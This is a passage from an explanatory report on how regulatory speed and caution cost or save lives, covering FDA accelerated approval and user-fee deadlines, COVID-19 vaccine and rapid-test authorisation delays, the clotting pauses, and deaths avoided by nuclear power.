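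The FDA has recently been strict with cancer drugs. In September 2026, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo stopped seeking accelerated approval for a lung cancer drug after the agency indicated that their data would not support it (Fidler, 2026, *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*). That month, the FDA also withdrew approval for one use of Zepzelca, another lung cancer drug, after six years on the market, because patients in the confirmatory trial had not lived longer (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

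For rare diseases, the FDA has moved the other way. Draft guidance from February 2026 proposes a "plausible mechanism" framework for treatments designed for one or a few patients, where a randomised trial is impossible. The company must identify the specific genetic or molecular fault and show that its treatment acts on it, according to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026). The legal standard for approval stays the same, as McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* (2026) points out. In October the agency began work on a broader framework for rare diseases. Its acting commissioner wrote in the FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026) that nearly 95 percent of patients with such diseases still have no approved treatment. The FDA is phasing out another fast route, a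 voucher programme that promised reviews within one or two months, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA shelves Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher program* (2026).

Reasoning from mechanism worked for imatinib but can fail. Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, gives boys a shortened version of the muscle protein they lack, and the FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2023. In the confirmatory trial, treated boys gained 0.65 points more than the placebo group on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that could have been due to chance. The FDA still gave it full approval for boys who could walk, partly because families valued smaller improvements that the trial was not designed to test. Several patients then died of liver failure, and the FDA demanded a halt to shipments. After parents protested, the FDA let treatment resume for boys who could walk.

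## Deadlines paid for by user fees

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in October 1992 to shorten the FDA's review of drugs, two months before the agency adopted accelerated approval, which shortens testing. Drug companies would pay the FDA a fee with each application, and the agency would spend the money on more reviewers and commit to deciding most applications by a set date.

The law is the closest thing to an experiment on speed in drug regulation, because it changed how long reviews took from a known date without changing what companies had to prove. Economists have used it to estimate what patients gained from earlier access, and political scientists have used it to study whether deadlines led the FDA to make worse decisions.

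### What the money bought

Before 1992, the FDA usually missed its legal time limit for reviewing drugs, without penalty. The 1992 user-fee law required the agency to act on 90 percent of applications within 12 months, or within six for "priority" drugs, those that improve markedly on existing treatments. Congress renews the law every five years and considers how well the FDA has met its deadlines, so missing them could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars. In 1997 Congress shortened the 12-month deadline to 10 months. The deadline is for a decision, so the FDA can also meet it by sending an application back for more work.

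By 2008, the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Some of that fall might have happened anyway. The FDA was already reviewing HIV drugs quickly before 1992, and no group of new drugs stayed under the old rules for comparison.

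### From drug sales to life-years

Tomas Philipson, the economist behind the $10 trillion estimate of 2026, had earlier studied the user-fee law. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) valued the faster access at 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. (An earlier draft of the paper gave 180,000 as the lower figure.) They estimated from drug sales how much companies and patients gained because those sales began sooner, and did not count patients who lived longer.

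Suppose a pill costs nothing to make, and 100 patients value it at amounts spread evenly between nothing and $100. The company earns most by charging $50. At that price, half the patients buy and it takes in $2,500. Those 50 patients value the pill at $75 on average, so together they gain another $1,250, which does not appear in sales records. If the company could instead charge each buyer the most that person would pay, $2,500 in sales would mean patients gained nothing. The estimate of what patients gain therefore depends on how much power over prices researchers assume the company has.

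| Who gained from faster approval | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Companies | $7–11 billion |
| Patients | $7–20 billion |
| Both together | $14–31 billion |

The published range of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years comes from dividing the combined gain to patients and companies by $100,000, a common value for one life-year. It therefore counts company profits as years of life. Profits may pay for research that helps later patients, but they are not health gained from earlier access. The patients' share alone comes to 70,000 to 200,000 life-years. All of these figures would halve at $200,000 per life-year.

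Gieringer's objection to Peltzman also applies here, since sales are a poor measure of health benefits. An allergy pill and a cancer drug with the same sales count for the same number of life-years. Naci and colleagues' later study of early access to cancer drugs is more convincing on this point because it used survival gains measured in trials.

### Why 56,000 is not a ceiling

Philipson and colleagues compared this gain with a loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. They looked at drugs that companies had submitted under the first two versions of the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that no patient had benefited from any of the drugs. Both assumptions exaggerate the harm, because companies also had to withdraw drugs that the FDA had approved slowly, and many patients do well on a drug that injures others.

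Other choices make the figure too low. It leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings, as well as any undiscovered dangers. It also depends on how many people the withdrawn drugs killed, which is very uncertain. In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx alone had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. At ten life-years per death, Vioxx would account for all 56,000 life-years if one in 16 of the 88,000 cases was fatal, and heart attacks kill a larger share than that. A slower review might not have kept Vioxx off the market, so this calculation doesn't measure the harm the law did, but it does mean that the figure is not an "extreme upper bound".

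### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who had linked faster reviews to rich patient groups, suspected that the harm was concentrated in the FDA's hurried decisions. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004. The agency approved 97 of them in the two months before their deadlines. Fourteen of those 97 (14 percent) were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a "black-box" warning, the FDA's strongest, compared with seven of the other 216 (3 percent).

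The FDA objected at once. Its drug evaluation director, Janet Woodcock, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. The agency also said the approval times in its own records were different. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, and colleagues then addressed the dispute in print.

The numbers are so small that a few wrong dates could change the result. If four of the 14 drugs with severe problems really belonged in the other group, the comparison would be 10 of 93 (11 percent) against 11 of 220 (5 percent), a difference that could be due to chance by the usual statistical standard. If only two were misplaced, the difference would still be clear.

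Carpenter returned to the question in 2012 with other colleagues, including Chattopadhyay, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which used a longer sample and more statistical controls. They first checked whether approvals bunched before deadlines. For standard drugs, the bunching moved when Congress moved the deadline.

| Deadline in force | Tenth month | Twelfth month |
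|---|---|---|
| None (before the 1992 law) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 12 months | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| 10 months | 7.8 | 3.8 |

*Relative chance of approval in that month, for drugs still under review.*

Decisions on priority drugs clustered in the sixth month, when their own deadline fell. This is good evidence that the deadlines affected when the FDA decided, since nothing about the drugs would explain why the peak for standard drugs moved from the twelfth month to the tenth.

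The evidence on safety is less precise. Among 337 drugs, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for those approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. The standard errors imply 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Drugs approved just before a deadline also had about 70 percent more safety alerts. Most of the 337 drugs must also have been in the 2008 sample, so the follow-up is a more careful analysis of much the same evidence, not an independent test.

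### Hurried decisions or harder drugs?

The FDA may take longer over drugs that worry its reviewers, in which case risky drugs would cluster near the deadline even if no one rushed. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience, and the link remained, but they could not control for doubts that only the reviewers knew about.

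If difficult drugs take longest to review, the drugs approved after the deadline should have had the most safety problems. *FDA deadlines may compromise drug safety by rushing approvals*, from the Harvard News Office, reports that they had fewer than the drugs approved just before it. But the FDA had sent some of the later applications back to the companies, which could then supply better data or a clearer label. The difference may therefore reflect the benefit of a second review more than the harm of rushing the first.

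If haste does damage, one likely place is the end of the review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. The FDA also sent fewer drugs to its advisory committees once it had deadlines. It is unclear whether drugs approved just before a deadline were sent to committees less often than others, because the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. Rushed labels would fit the pattern of later black-box warnings, which often contain information that a better label would have given doctors from the start.

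Carpenter accepted that nobody could point to a particular drug and say that two more months would have made the difference.

### How a faster system can be better and still rush

Philipson and colleagues compared reviews under the law with what would have happened without it, while Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved under the law with one another. Their results are compatible because, if the law shortened nearly every review, patients could gain overall even though the FDA made worse decisions in the last weeks before a deadline. Carpenter and colleagues themselves say the net benefits may still have been positive.

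The 2008 figures allow a rough estimate of the harm needed to reverse that balance. Of the 97 drugs approved just before a deadline, 14 had severe problems; at the other drugs' rate, about three would have. If the deadlines caused all 11 extra cases, each of those drugs would have to have caused the loss of about 6,000 to 18,000 life-years on average to cancel the patients' share of Philipson's gain, which was 70,000 to 200,000 life-years. One widely used drug like Vioxx could easily do that, but it seems a lot for an average drug, especially as some of the 11 may only have gained a new warning.

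Nobody knows how much harm each drug caused, however. The 2012 study links each safety withdrawal to about 30,000 additional reports of deaths. If the drugs had caused those deaths, and each death had shortened a life by even one year, the harm would outweigh the gain. But the reports record only suspected reactions, and doctors never report many of the reactions they see. The study treats the number as only suggestive.

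Withdrawal rates changed little after 1992. GAO found in 2002 that companies had withdrawn, for safety reasons, 3.1 percent of the new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5 percent of those approved from 1993 to 2000, though there had been less time to discover the later drugs' dangers. In separate studies published in 2008, which counted reports of serious reactions instead, the economist Mary Olson found more reports for drugs that the FDA had reviewed faster, while Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang found no significant link between review speed and reports.

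Most of the benefit may not depend on strict deadlines. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and in the 2012 study higher staffing was associated with faster approval. Carpenter thought Congress should keep the deadlines but rely more on extra staff and steady funding. By 2008 the FDA had told its managers that they could miss a deadline if necessary.

### The drug lag reversed

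Wardell and Lasagna found that between 1962 and 1971, new drugs more often reached Britain before the United States than the other way round. By the 2000s the order had changed. In *New England Journal of Medicine* papers from 2012 and 2017, Nicholas Downing and colleagues compared the FDA with the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada.

| Agency | Median review, 2001–2010 | Median review, 2011–2015 |
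|---|---|---|
| FDA | 322 days | 306 days |
| European Medicines Agency | 366 days | 383 days |
| Health Canada | 393 days | – |

In the first period, 64 percent of the new drugs approved in both the United States and Europe were approved first in the United States, as were 86 percent of those approved in both the United States and Canada. The order of approval exaggerates the FDA's speed, because companies often apply first in the United States, where drug prices are highest. Review times avoid this problem because they are measured from the date of each application. The FDA's reviews were still shorter than Europe's, by about six weeks in the first period and 11 weeks in the second.

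Critics can therefore no longer show that American reviews are slow by comparing them with Europe's, as they could with beta blockers. By that comparison, delay now mainly harms Europeans and Canadians. Estimating the harm to Americans requires either comparing the FDA with a faster system that does not yet exist or counting the years of testing as delay.

### Reviews in weeks

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which promised a decision in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. A product could qualify if it met a large unmet medical need, for example, but also if it was affordable or if its manufacturing moved to the United States. Reviewers from different fields would discuss each application in a council, and the legal standard for approval stayed the same.

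*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs that received them, several at least eight months sooner than usual. How many lives that saved depends on the drugs. One was a higher dose of Wegovy, a weight-loss drug already on sale, and another was a gene therapy for inherited deafness. Making a new cholesterol pill, also among the voucher drugs, available eight months earlier could prevent more deaths if enough patients take it.

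Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA: Former OND head criticizes CNPV program*. Other critics suspected that the FDA favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as lower prices. Carpenter's results are another reason for caution, since a target of one or two months gives reviewers far less time to reconsider than the deadlines he studied. It is too early to compare the safety of the voucher drugs, because the warnings and withdrawals in his studies often came years after approval.

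Reuters reported in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the programme, which the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, denies. The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May, and its career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme. The FDA's ordinary cancer reviews were already fast, and McGovern notes that a new pancreatic cancer drug with a voucher won approval at about the usual speed for a breakthrough cancer drug, without going through the voucher council.

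Review speed also depends on having enough staff. In spring 2025 the department cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said it would spare drug reviewers. That June the FDA missed its deadline for sebetralstat, a pill for a hereditary swelling disease. The manufacturer, KalVista, said the agency had blamed a heavy workload and limited resources. The FDA approved the drug a few weeks later.

The FDA still has no permanent commissioner. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, in November 2026, but analysts did not expect that to disrupt the agency (Gardner 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). The user-fee law comes up for renewal in 2027. The National Center for Health Research (NCHR) has complained that one section of the FDA's current commitment letter under the law lists many steps to ease approvals but does not mention solid evidence of safety or effectiveness.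 NCHR wants the next agreement to state that approval is still based on two well-designed studies.

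## COVID-19 vaccines and tests

The FDA reviewed the first COVID-19 vaccines in about three weeks, faster than the target its later voucher programme set. Critics still blamed the agency for thousands of deaths, and this time the public could see that people were dying during the review.

### Eleven months from design to authorisation

Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna finished designing its vaccine two days later, according to Gigafact. The vaccine uses mRNA, which instructs the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus, so Moderna could design it from the sequence alone. The company completed a first batch on 7 February, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, according to Moderna's *Phase 3 study being conducted in collaboration with NIH and BARDA*.

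| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design to first volunteer | 13 January – 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials | 16 March – 27 July | 133 |
| Phase III, up to the application | 27 July – 30 November | 126 |
| FDA review | 30 November – 18 December | 18 |

Human trials took three quarters of the 340 days, and the review took about a twentieth. Pfizer applied on 20 November and received authorisation on 11 December. Both companies received an emergency use authorisation, a temporary permission that requires less evidence than full approval.

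Companies normally finish one trial phase before starting the next, and expand production only after approval. In 2020 they overlapped some trial phases with each other and with animal studies, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine programme, also paid companies to start manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Production still fell behind. NPR's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall* (2021) reports that Pfizer's contract projected 40 million doses by the end of the year, but the company released 16 million.

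### What a six-month delay would have cost

Gieringer had to ask experts how much new drugs had reduced death rates. Much less is uncertain in a pandemic, because one disease is killing people, health authorities count the deaths every day, and a large trial has just measured how well the product works. In December 2020 Alex Tabarrok tweeted that 14,696 Americans had died of COVID-19 since Pfizer applied for authorisation, as he recalls in *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* on Marginal Revolution. But authorising the vaccine immediately would not have saved most of them, because Pfizer had few doses and a vaccine takes about two weeks to start protecting people.

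Mulligan made a fuller calculation, for a hypothetical delay of six months. He assumed that COVID-19 killed 500,000 Americans a year and that the vaccine prevented 90 percent of deaths:

0.5 years × 500,000 deaths × 0.9 × $2.1 million ≈ $0.47 trillion

This represents 225,000 lives. The value of $2.1 million per death is low because most of the dead were old or already ill. Mulligan started from a value of a statistical life of $9.8 million and multiplied it by 4.1/19.1, because the people who died had lost an average of 4.1 years, adjusted for health and discounted, compared with 19.1 for the general population. Without this adjustment, the total would be $2.2 trillion.

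His second method also counts the value of the ordinary activities people gave up to avoid infection. Suppose a vaccine cuts the risk of dying from each contact by 90 percent, and people respond by tripling their contacts. Deaths then fall by only 70 percent, but people can work, eat out and visit family again. The second method counts both the smaller fall in deaths and the value of the extra activity, while the first leaves out the change in behaviour.

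Mulligan valued the economic activity a vaccine would restore by using his estimate of the cost of shutting down everything nonessential. *Economic Activity and the Value of Medical Innovation during a Pandemic* (Mulligan 2021) puts that cost at almost $18,000 per household per quarter, or $4.3 trillion nationwide every six months. Private production would be 25.4 percent lower during such a shutdown. If a vaccine raised production by 5 percent, he therefore counted 5/25.4 of the $4.3 trillion, or $0.85 trillion, as the value of the activity regained.

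| Rise in production | Activity regained | Deaths avoided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.51 | 0.17–0.35 | 0.68–0.86 |
| 5% | 0.85 | 0.17–0.35 | 1.02–1.20 |
| 10% | 1.70 | 0.17–0.35 | 1.87–2.05 |

*Trillions of dollars for a six-month delay, if the vaccine cuts deaths by 33 to 67 percent.*

Most of each total comes from activity, and Mulligan assumed the 3 to 10 percent figure rather than estimating it. In his model, the two methods should roughly agree if people cut back only as much as the danger justified. He suggests that either one of his numbers is wrong or the country cut back too much. If it cut back too much, part of the $0.7 trillion to $2.1 trillion is the cost of overreacting, and a faster FDA was only one way to avoid that cost.

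### Schools, thermometers and tests

While people waited for a vaccine, they turned to untested substitutes, and Mulligan's main example is closing schools. He cites a study in which maths results fell by an average of 14.2 percentage points, and teaching fully in person reduced the loss by 10.1 points. About a fifth of adults also skipped or delayed medical care for serious problems because they feared infection. A regulator that compares a vaccine only with a placebo misses these harms.

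Mulligan's argument is stronger for the winter of 2020–21 than for the start of the pandemic. Most states closed their schools on 16 March 2020, the day the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine, so no change to the approval rules could have prevented those closures. By the winter, many districts had made reopening conditional on vaccinating teachers. Even then the closures were a choice, since Denmark had begun reopening its primary schools in April 2020 without a vaccine. He also says that any effect of closures on infection is hard to detect. But in a 2020 *JAMA* paper, Auger and colleagues found fewer cases and deaths in states that closed schools early, though they could not fully separate the effect of closures from that of other measures taken at the same time.

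The FDA also controlled COVID-19 tests. Commercial and university laboratories had developed some by February 2020 but needed the agency's permission to use them. The economist John Cochrane, whom Mulligan quotes, complained that a shop could sell a thermometer to detect a COVID-19 fever but not an imperfect test that would detect far more cases.

The same dispute arose over rapid home tests. The FDA did not authorise the first one for sale without a prescription until December 2020. The agency judged them against laboratory tests, which are more sensitive but slower. Suppose infected people are contagious for five days and take a test on the first. A laboratory test that detects 95 percent of cases but takes three days to give a result can lead them to isolate for at most 38 percent of their contagious days. A rapid test that detects 70 percent of cases can lead them to isolate for up to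 70 percent of those days. The epidemiologist Michael Mina said the agency was "inadvertently killing people", and Vivek Murthy, then the nominee for surgeon general, agreed that it had been too conservative. The number of deaths is hard to estimate because it depends on how many people would have isolated after a positive result and how many would have taken risks after a false negative.

### Would earlier authorisation have helped?

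The economist Garett Jones argued that releasing a vaccine a few weeks earlier would probably have saved at least 100,000 American lives, according to Marginal Revolution's *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* (2022). Pfizer had planned to first analyze its results after 32 people in the trial fell ill, but it waited until 94 had. It announced the results on 9 November 2020, then waited another 11 days for safety data. In October the FDA had asked for a median of two months' follow-up after the final dose, which the trials would reach in the third week of November, according to The Spectator Australia.

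Brendan Borrell, a journalist who wrote a book about the vaccine race, thinks this requirement delayed vaccination by two to three weeks at most. In a passage quoted in Hot Air's *How many Americans died because the FDA delayed the COVID vaccines* (2022), he says the figure of 100,000 is based on an assumed delay of six to eight weeks.

Even a delay in authorisation does little harm when there are few doses to distribute. Earlier permission would have released the doses in stock, but it would not have increased production. In August 2020 health officials expected two million Pfizer doses in October, but by the end of October they had dropped the forecast.

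Borrell would have sent the few available doses to nursing homes, where 1.4 million people lived and about 5,000 were dying of COVID-19 each week, or 10,000 to 15,000 over two to three weeks. If 80 percent of residents had accepted the vaccine and it had prevented 80 percent of deaths among them, starting earlier would have saved 6,400 to 9,600 lives. The true number is probably lower, because this estimate assumes enough doses for every home and enough staff to give them all at once. It leaves out older people living elsewhere, but vaccinating them would have taken more doses.

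The FDA had a reason for requiring the extra safety data. *COVID-19 vaccines* (2024) describes doctors' warnings of an "October surprise", a vaccine that President Trump would release prematurely to help him win the election. The share of Americans willing to be vaccinated fell from 72 percent in May to 51 percent in September, according to Econlib. Borrell replies that low confidence would not have mattered at first, because supply took about four months to catch up with demand. But it did matter later, and refusal very likely killed more people than the delay of two or three weeks. When the American toll had reached 700,000, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm said that 400,000 of those people had died since vaccines became available (CIDRAP), though many of them died in the first winter, before they could get a dose. No one knows whether the safety rule persuaded anyone to accept the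 vaccine.

Nursing-home residents could also have received the vaccine before authorisation, under a compassionate use programme like the one that gave AIDS patients unapproved drugs. Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, reportedly asked two senior health officials to encourage Pfizer and Moderna to apply, but no such programme went ahead.

The case against the FDA is stronger for doses that had already been made. Britain authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine at the end of December 2020. Two months later, Pipes (2021) called it indefensible that the FDA still wanted data from an American trial while thousands of Americans were dying every day. By mid-March the US government held about seven million doses that could not be used in the country, and it lent four million to Mexico and Canada.

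In other countries, the obstacle was sometimes money. Tabarrok (2024) writes that Australia bought its vaccines late because it bargained over trivial price cuts. Its regulator was also slow, allowing Pfizer's vaccine for children aged 12 to 15 more than ten weeks after the FDA did, according to a critical article quoted on Marginal Revolution.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

An ordinary vaccine trial must wait for participants to catch the disease. Pfizer enrolled more than 40,000 people, and its main analysis counted 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose volunteers to the virus. If half of the unvaccinated volunteers become infected and the vaccine prevents 90 percent of infections, the trial needs only about 12 people per group, according to the formula used earlier for AIDS trials.

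The bioethicist Nir Eyal and colleagues proposed challenge trials in March 2020, and thousands of people volunteered. Opponents objected that doctors had no cure for anyone who became seriously ill. The first COVID-19 challenge study, in Britain, began exposing volunteers to the virus in March 2021, after months of preparing the virus and getting permission. It exposed 36 people aged 18 to 29. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill.

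Even if researchers had started a challenge trial sooner and shown in September 2020 that a vaccine worked, they would have saved almost no time unless the FDA had also relaxed its safety rule and the companies had made more doses. The rule required two months' follow-up of thousands of people, which the big trials reached only in late November.

In 2020, Berry and colleagues simulated different trial designs and found a similarly modest benefit from challenge trials. A challenge trial saved about 8,000 more American lives than the next best design, but only if researchers could set it up quickly or the epidemic spread slowly. In most other scenarios, an adaptive trial, which researchers can stop or change as results arrive, did better. Challenge trials might have been more useful in 2021 for testing smaller doses that would have stretched the vaccine supply.

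### From 2.5 million lives saved to 20 million

The harm from any delay depends on how many lives the vaccines saved, and published estimates of that number differ widely. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (*The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, 2022), Watson, Barnsley and colleagues modelled the spread of the virus in 185 countries, excluding China. They fitted the model to the deaths that occurred, then reran it without vaccines. The run without vaccines had 14.4 million more deaths when they used officially reported deaths, and 19.8 million more when they used excess deaths, the number above what would be expected in a normal year.

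Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024*, found only 2.5 million lives saved over nearly four years, with a range of 1.4 million to 4.0 million. They calculated the number separately for each age group:

lives saved = people vaccinated × share who would have caught the virus × share of those who would have died × effectiveness

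Among a million vaccinated people over 70 living at home, the vaccine saves 2,700 lives if 20 percent would have caught the virus, 1.8 percent of those would have died, and the vaccine prevents 75 percent of deaths. The overall estimate is 14.8 million life-years saved, or about six for each life saved.

Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that vaccines saved about 1.1 million lives before the Omicron variant spread in late 2021, roughly a thirteenth of the lower Watson figure. One reason for the gap is that the two groups made different assumptions about what would have happened without vaccines. Watson and colleagues assumed that people would have had as much contact as they actually did, including the rise after governments lifted restrictions because people were vaccinated. Without vaccines, many governments would have kept those restrictions, so the model probably overstates the deaths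 avoided. It also leaves out the cost of the restrictions, which Mulligan's second method is meant to capture.

Ioannidis and colleagues assumed a lower risk of death from each infection. Owusu-Boaitey, Böttcher and colleagues (2026) dispute that assumption in *Agreement between seroprevalence- and model-based estimates of COVID-19 burden*. They argue that the underlying surveys often tested unrepresentative volunteers and that many countries under-reported deaths. Other estimates of the risk would imply about ten times as many lives saved.

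Regional studies also suggest that 2.5 million is too low. Ioannidis and colleagues cite one that found 1.6 million lives saved in 34 European countries and territories by March 2023, and another that found 1.18 million in Latin America and the Caribbean by May 2022. Together these exceed the 2.5 million they estimate worldwide, without counting anyone in the United States or Asia. The true number is probably several million, between the two global estimates.

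The benefit was far from even through the first year. *Estimating behavioural relaxation induced by COVID-19 vaccines* puts the reduction in deaths during the first months of vaccination at about 1 percent in London and 51 percent in São Paulo. If the benefit had been even, a month's delay would have led to 1.2 million more deaths on the lower Watson figure and about 90,000 more on the other.

The vaccines were worth their cost on any of these numbers. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) compares the $79.4 billion spent on developing and delivering the vaccines with benefits of $6.4 trillion to $64 trillion. The paper relies on Watson's model, but a tenth of its lowest benefit estimate would still be about eight times the cost.

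### The clotting pauses

In March 2021 Denmark, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and other countries stopped giving AstraZeneca's vaccine after reports of rare but dangerous blood clots, often in the veins of the brain, together with a shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The European Medicines Agency concluded on 18 March that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most of the larger countries resumed within days, though Denmark never did. Britain did not pause, and by the end of March it had recorded 79 cases, 19 of them fatal, after 20 million doses, or about one death per million doses.

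The Winton Centre at the University of Cambridge compared the risks by age, using the low infection rate in Britain that spring.

| Age | Intensive-care admissions prevented in 16 weeks | Serious clotting cases caused |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

*Per 100,000 people vaccinated.*

Four days is a twenty-eighth of 16 weeks, so a four-day pause would lead to about 0.5 extra intensive-care admissions per 100,000 people in their sixties. That is more than the 0.2 clotting cases the vaccine would cause, which a short pause would only postpone. For people in their twenties, the vaccine did slightly more harm than good on these measures. The figures support Britain's decision on 7 April to offer people under 30 a different vaccine and keep using this one for everyone else. Infection was more common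 in much of continental Europe, which made a pause for older people more harmful there.

The United States paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on 13 April, after six cases of the same reaction, one of them fatal, among about seven million recipients. It lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. By then officials knew of 15 cases and three deaths. Americans could usually get Pfizer's or Moderna's vaccine instead, so this pause probably caused fewer deaths than a similar one in Europe. It mattered most for people who were hard to reach for a second dose, such as the homeless, because Johnson & Johnson's vaccine needed only one.

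Both pauses coincided with a loss of trust in the paused vaccine. In YouGov polls, the share of people who thought AstraZeneca's vaccine safe fell from 54 to 36 percent in Italy and from 59 to 38 percent in Spain between February and March. In Britain, where people heard the same news but use of the vaccine continued, 77 percent still thought it safe. In the United States, the share who thought Johnson & Johnson's vaccine safe fell from 52 to 37 percent.

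The evidence that people turned against vaccination in general is weaker. A Danish survey by Sønderskov, Dinesen and Østergaard (2021) found that willingness to be vaccinated held up after the suspension. American vaccinations peaked in mid-April, when the Johnson & Johnson pause began, but according to Borrell, supply caught up with demand at the same time, so the number would probably have fallen anyway.

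## Nuclear power held back or shut down

For most of the past fifty years, countries that closed nuclear power stations, or decided not to build them, have generated the electricity from coal or gas instead. Burning coal in particular releases fine particles, and gases that form more of them in the air. People who breathe these particles for years are more likely to die of heart and lung disease. As with delayed drugs, nobody can identify the individual victims, so researchers have to estimate how many there are.

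### Deaths per unit of electricity

Analyses usually start with the number of deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh) of electricity. A large reactor produces about eight TWh a year. The rates below come from a 2007 *Lancet* paper by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson. Kharecha and Hansen used them in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013) to estimate how many lives nuclear power has saved.

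| Source | Deaths per TWh | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Coal, China | 77 | 19–308 |
| Coal, Europe | 28.7 | 7–114 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 | 0.7–11 |
| Nuclear | 0.07 | – |

Each rate counts deaths from accidents and pollution across the whole fuel cycle, from mining to waste disposal. The accident figures, which include miners' deaths, come from records. The pollution figures come from a model that estimates how much a power station adds to the pollution people breathe, then multiplies this by the extra risk of death found in long-term health studies.

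For radiation, the model assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose (the "linear no-threshold" assumption). If a million people each receive one millisievert, less than half a year's natural background radiation, the model predicts about 50 cancer deaths. No survey could detect these among the 200,000 or more cancer deaths expected in such a group anyway. By this method Kharecha and Hansen attribute 4,900 deaths to nuclear power between 1971 and 2009. They think the true number may be far lower, because a United Nations committee could firmly attribute only 43 deaths to radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Other projections are much higher, such as the 30,000 to 60,000 eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl predicted in a 2006 report for Green members of the European Parliament. The world's reactors produced roughly 66,000 TWh from 1971 to 2009, so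 60,000 deaths would add 0.9 deaths per TWh, and nuclear power would still have a lower death rate than gas.

Kharecha and Hansen assumed that without nuclear power, coal would have supplied about 95 percent of this electricity and gas the rest. They argue that most reactors date from before 1990, when gas plants suited to running all day were not yet available. On that assumption, each TWh of nuclear power prevented about 27 deaths, for a total of 1.84 million. Uncertainty in coal's death rate alone could make the total four times as large or a quarter as large. If gas had replaced all the nuclear power, the total would be only about 180,000.

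Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues criticised the paper for neglecting other replacements for fossil fuels. Kharecha and Hansen replied that they had not presumed nuclear power was the only major alternative. The criticism matters little for the past, since wind, solar and similar sources supplied only 2 percent of the world's electricity even in the 2000s. It matters much more for their forecast that nuclear power could prevent between 420,000 and 7 million deaths by 2050. Kharecha and Hansen accept that this forecast is an upper limit because wind and solar power cause about as few deaths per TWh as nuclear.

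The European coal rate may also be too high for other countries. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, the US National Research Council calculated that replacing the country's 104 reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year. At the European rate, generating the reactors' output of about 780 TWh from coal would have caused about 22,000.

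### Germany: from lost electricity to deaths

In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station, and three reactors melted down. Within days Germany took eight of its seventeen reactors offline, and it never restarted them. It had closed ten in total by the end of 2017, and it closed the last in 2023.

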